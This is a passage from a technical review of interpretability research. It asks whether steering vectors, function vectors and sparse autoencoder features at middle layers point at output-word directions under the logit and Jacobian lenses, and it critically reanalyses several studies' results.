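Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, found an even larger difference between raw and transported vectors. They connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, and edited its activations at the image tokens. With pushes of equal size, directions carried back through the Jacobian flipped the result in 22 to 24 of 24 cases, while raw unembedding rows flipped at most one. But in the same test on the much smaller Qwen3 models, at most 1 of 12 cases flipped,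 so transport doesn't guarantee that a push will work.

One possible reason for failure is the averaging. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like the Jacobian of any particular context. Suppose J leaves the two coordinates alone in half of all contexts and swaps them in the other half. The average is

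J̄ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]],

which sends (1, −1) to zero, although in every actual context that push changes gender. The transported gender direction is J̄ᵀ(1, 0) = (0.5, 0.5). Adding it raises the log-odds of female by 0.5 in both kinds of context, but it raises the log-odds of French by 1.

Ostrow and colleagues show that the average Jacobian favours directions whose effects grow across layers, stay steady across token positions and agree across contexts. They confirmed this pattern in four open models. The Jacobian lens is therefore best suited to concepts that work in much the same way across positions and contexts. FishBack avoids this averaging by computing the Jacobian for each context, but in the larger models this takes a few hundred partial passes through the network per case.

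Some evidence suggests that middle layers keep part of the unembedding's geometry. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a map from one model's unembedding vectors to another's, then uses the same map to transfer steering vectors between the models. It reports that the transferred vectors mostly had effects similar to those of the originals, for example when moved from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B one. We would not expect this to work if the steering vectors' coordinates were unrelated to those of the unembedding vectors. But the result shows only that the relationship between the two kinds of vector is similar in both models. An unembedding vector might still need to be transformed before it could steer either model.

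### Rebuilding a working vector from its words

We can also start with a vector that is known to steer and test whether its output words are enough to reconstruct it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with *function vectors*, which come from the outputs of attention heads while a model infers a task, such as giving antonyms, from a few examples. Adding a function vector at a middle layer can make the model perform the task without examples.

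Todd and colleagues decoded each function vector into a probability for every token. They then optimised a new vector to match the probabilities of the top 100 tokens, and inserted it in place of the original. Matching these probabilities was usually not enough to produce a working function vector. *AlgoTrace* (2025) repeated the test with vectors for steps in reasoning, and the rebuilt vector almost always had a weaker effect than the original.

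These results show that a list of likely words can leave out what makes a vector work, but not that the missing part is unrelated to the output. The relative probabilities of 100 tokens impose only 99 constraints on a vector with thousands of entries, so the optimisation can return a vector that differs from the original in almost all other directions. Todd and colleagues also rebuilt vectors from all 50,000 tokens, but that many probabilities nearly determine the vector, so a rebuilt version could work because it is close to the original.

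Both studies also decode the vectors with the raw output table, without a Jacobian to account for the later layers. A middle-layer vector might promote words only after those layers transform it, in which case its top words under the raw table would be the wrong ones to rebuild it from.

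## Do vectors that steer middle layers point at output words?

Rebuilding a function vector from its most likely words usually fails, but that could be a failure of the optimisation. A more direct test is whether a vector that steers from a middle layer already points along the concept's unembedding direction. For example, a vector that makes a model write past tenses might have a large dot product with γ("walked") − γ("walk") and similar differences. Most published tests instead multiply the vector by the output table and look at the highest-scoring tokens, which is a rougher measure.

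### Steering without a readable answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied 12 tasks, such as giving a country's capital, a word's antonym or a word's first letter, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf wrote eight prompt templates per task and extracted function vectors for each. To do this, he ran 15 questions with and without five worked examples each, then subtracted the average last-token activations without examples from the average with them. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on a question without examples should have the same effect as including the examples. He also tested each vector on the task's other seven templates, for a total of 4,032 template pairs, and most vectors worked nearly as well on those templates.

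He then applied the logit lens to the bare questions, without adding any vector, and checked whether the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any layer. Steering and reading each counted as successful if their accuracy exceeded 0.10. The 72 combinations of task and model divided as follows:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

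Cases where steering worked but the lens couldn't decode the answer were more common than the reverse, which Nadaf had expected to find. In base Llama, the best vector for capitals worked 88% of the time, while the lens decoded the right capital for at most 5.6% of questions. He reports that steering worked best at layers 2–8, while answers became readable only at layers 28–32.

The counts depend on how Nadaf applied the threshold. His definition uses the average steering accuracy over the eight templates, but his counts match those obtained from the best template's accuracy. For example, naming the category a word belongs to counts as steerable in base Llama because one template reached 0.40, although the average was 0.085. Applying the stated definition to the averages in the appendix gives 9 cases of steering without readability and 8 of the reverse. Three of those 8 come from a sentiment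 task with only two possible answers, positive and negative, so guessing would pass the readability threshold. Without those three, the split is 9 to 5, instead of Nadaf's 10 to 3.

A bigger problem is that the two measurements come from different runs of the model. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction. A score of 5.6% there means base Llama rarely had the right capital among its ten most likely next tokens, which fits its 8% accuracy on the bare questions. The vector made the model produce an answer it wouldn't otherwise have given. This doesn't show that the logit lens would fail to read the answer while the model is producing it.

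Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of readable object colours rose from 1.2% to 91.8%. In base Llama, the share of readable capitals never exceeded 7.8% at any layer after the injection. If those layers include the last one, this is hard to reconcile with 88% steering accuracy, because the next token is chosen from that layer's prediction. The scoring may explain the gap, since steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, whereas the lens test counted only one particular token in the next position. A model that writes "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test but fail the lens test.

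The first-letter task, which accounts for three of the ten mismatches, has a similar problem. The scoring accepts the letter anywhere in the output, apparently ignoring case, so a model that just repeats "apple" would be marked correct.

The gap between the best steering layer and the later layer where the answer becomes readable is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. Averaged over tasks, the best steering layer was about 11 of 32 in the Llama models, 13 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 42 in Gemma. Where both layers could be determined, the median gap was 12 layers. We would expect some gap anyway, because an intervention has to come before the computation it changes.

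### Stronger decoders

The answer may be present in the middle layers in a form that can't be decoded with the raw output table. Nadaf tested this with a diagonal tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. It made the answer readable in only 1 of 14 cases (this check starts from 14 mismatches instead of 10). But a diagonal lens can't mix coordinates, so it couldn't undo the swap in the four-word model, whose later layers exchange the two coordinates. The result doesn't rule out that the middle layers represent the answer in a different coordinate system.

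He then trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the activations and tested it on questions not used in training. As a control, he trained a copy on shuffled answers and required the real network to beat it by at least 0.05. The network resolved five of the ten mismatches. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the right letter was among its top ten predictions 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens.

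The five remaining cases are weak evidence that the information is absent. Three concern object colours. The task uses only about eight colours, so ten guesses can cover nearly all of them whatever the object, and the control did as well as the real network. A fourth concerns synonyms, where the network may have failed because most of the test answers had probably never appeared as answers in training. The same problem may explain why it scored only 5.6% on past tenses in base Llama, where the logit lens scored 67.8%. The last case is first letters in base Llama, where the network barely beat the control.

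### The words a vector points at

Nadaf's most relevant test applies the output table to the function vectors. The same vector has to work for the capitals of both France and Japan, so it can't point only at "Paris", but it could point at capital cities in general. He therefore measured what share of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. The average ranged from 0.3% to 3.5% across models. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy had top tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise reports "only limited interpretability" for the top tokens of instruction-following vectors in three Llama models.

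This is good evidence that the vectors aren't simply lists of likely answers in output coordinates. But a vector could still lie partly along the unembedding direction for past tense. Suppose it raises the score of "walked" by 1 more than that of "walk", does the same for every other verb, and raises a few dozen rare fragments by 3. The top 50 tokens would be fragments, but the vector would still favour past-tense forms. Taking its dot product with the word-pair differences would detect this.

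The top tokens may also change once we account for the later layers. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, carried function vectors to the output with an average Jacobian before applying the output table. Their vectors came from the outputs of individual attention heads. The table gives median ranks for the capital-city task, using the head with the clearest result in each model:

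| Words | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals in the worked examples | 9 | 23 |
| Capitals kept for testing | 37 | 52 |
| Other capitals | 34 | 89 |
| Unrelated words | about 21,000 | |

These ranks are out of about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 and 256,000 for Gemma, so the vectors clearly point at capital cities, including ones the examples never mentioned. The result for past tenses was much less clear in Gemma, where the held-out ones had a median rank of 1,550. Adler and colleagues note that raw and transported readings mostly agree in GPT-2's late layers, where its best head is. The GPT-2 result therefore doesn't show that transport was necessary.

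### Vectors trained to steer

A function vector is a difference between averages, so parts of it may have nothing to do with steering. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors directly for their effect, using reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to maths problems. They trained one vector at one layer and left the rest of the model fixed. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 14.3% without a vector and 43.8% after training the whole model. Training a vector at the last layer raised it to 29.4%, and training one at layer 14 raised it to 40.0%.

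The last-layer vector does point at an output word. Its closest token is "To", with a cosine of 0.37, and the vector mainly affects the first word of the answer. Sinii and colleagues found that adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. The corresponding vector in Llama-3.1-8B favoured "Step" and "final", but no token had a cosine above 0.12.

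In Qwen, vectors from earlier layers caused similar average changes in the final activations, with cosines of at least 0.75 between them. The cosines between these changes and the one caused by the last-layer vector were only about 0.21. So the earlier vectors have a fairly consistent effect at the output, but it isn't mainly a push towards "To". Later layers might respond similarly to many disturbances, so a comparison with random vectors would show how much of this consistency comes from training.

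The vector at the second-to-last layer shows how much a single layer can add. When it bypassed the last layer, it had about the same effect as the last-layer vector. When it bypassed only the attention part of that layer, it kept more than half its gain in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. Much of the effect therefore depends on the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each position separately. In Qwen, the vector made the model more likely to write "To", but also to write "calculations" instead of "solution" or to start a comment in Python code.

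### Features that detect and features that promote

Sparse autoencoders let researchers study detection and steering separately, because each feature has encoder weights that determine when it is active and a decoder vector that can be added to the model's activations. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) multiplied each decoder vector by the output table and calculated two scores from the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

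The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the *output score*, they amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

(1 − r/|V|)·p,

where r and p are the rank and probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this quantity.

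Among 100 features sampled from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, those in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

For example, a layer-8 feature that responds to "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Its top tokens are all forms of "primary", but adding it at high strength makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and adding it produces sentences about hair. So even when a vector's top tokens make sense, they may not be the words it promotes.

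Output scores also help to choose features for steering. Without selection, generated texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's top 20. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4. The test partly repeats the selection criterion, because both use the same top 20 tokens.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test because it uses a language model to judge whether the text expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, selecting features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the combined score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are improvements by factors of 1.9 and 1.2 over the unselected features. Arad and colleagues report a twofold to threefold improvement, measured against AxBench's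 published results. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The selection also drops concepts whose features fail, so the remaining concepts may be easier.

Detection and steering are somewhat related. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features that closely resemble a probe direction tend to steer about equally well. The low scores in the middle layers are ambiguous, because the raw output table may give the wrong 20 tokens for features there.

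### Different coordinates or a triggered computation?

These findings have two plausible explanations. One is that middle layers represent "capital city" in different coordinates from the output, and later layers translate from one to the other. The other is that the vector triggers a computation, such as looking up the capital of whatever country the prompt mentions, so it need not correspond to any fixed set of words. Nadaf favours the second explanation and describes function vectors as "computational instructions".

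Adler and colleagues' results support the explanation based on coordinates, at least for capitals, and so does the consistent final shift that Sinii and colleagues found. A fixed shift can still produce a different answer for each country. Suppose that after a question about France the model gives "a" a score of 6, "Paris" 4 and "Tokyo" 2. Adding 3 to every capital's score makes "Paris" the most likely word, because it already scored higher than "Tokyo". In GPT-2, the capital-city vector seems to do little more than raise every capital's score. It made a capital the top reply to all 120 test questions, but the correct one only once.

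To distinguish the explanations, we could measure how the vector changes the log-odds of "Paris" against "Tokyo" in questions about France and about Japan. If later layers translate the vector v with the same Jacobian J in both contexts, then, leaving normalisation aside, the change in both is

(Jv)·(γ("Paris") − γ("Tokyo")).

A vector that means only "capital city" should leave the log-odds almost unchanged. If the vector triggers a lookup, the log-odds should rise for France and fall for Japan. The final normalisation could also change the log-odds, but mostly in the opposite direction, because lengthening the residual stream shrinks the existing log-odds.

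*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* approximates a direction as a positive combination of a few transported word vectors. A second test could approximate a function vector this way, then steer with the approximation and the remainder separately. If the approximation worked about as well as the whole vector, a difference in coordinates would explain most of the mismatch with the raw output table. If only the remainder worked, the vector's effect would not come from the words it points at.

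According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nadaf's best vector for capitals in base Llama worked at layer 4 of 32, about 13% of the way through. If the approximation failed there, the lens might be the cause, so a vector that steers from layer 15 would be a clearer test.
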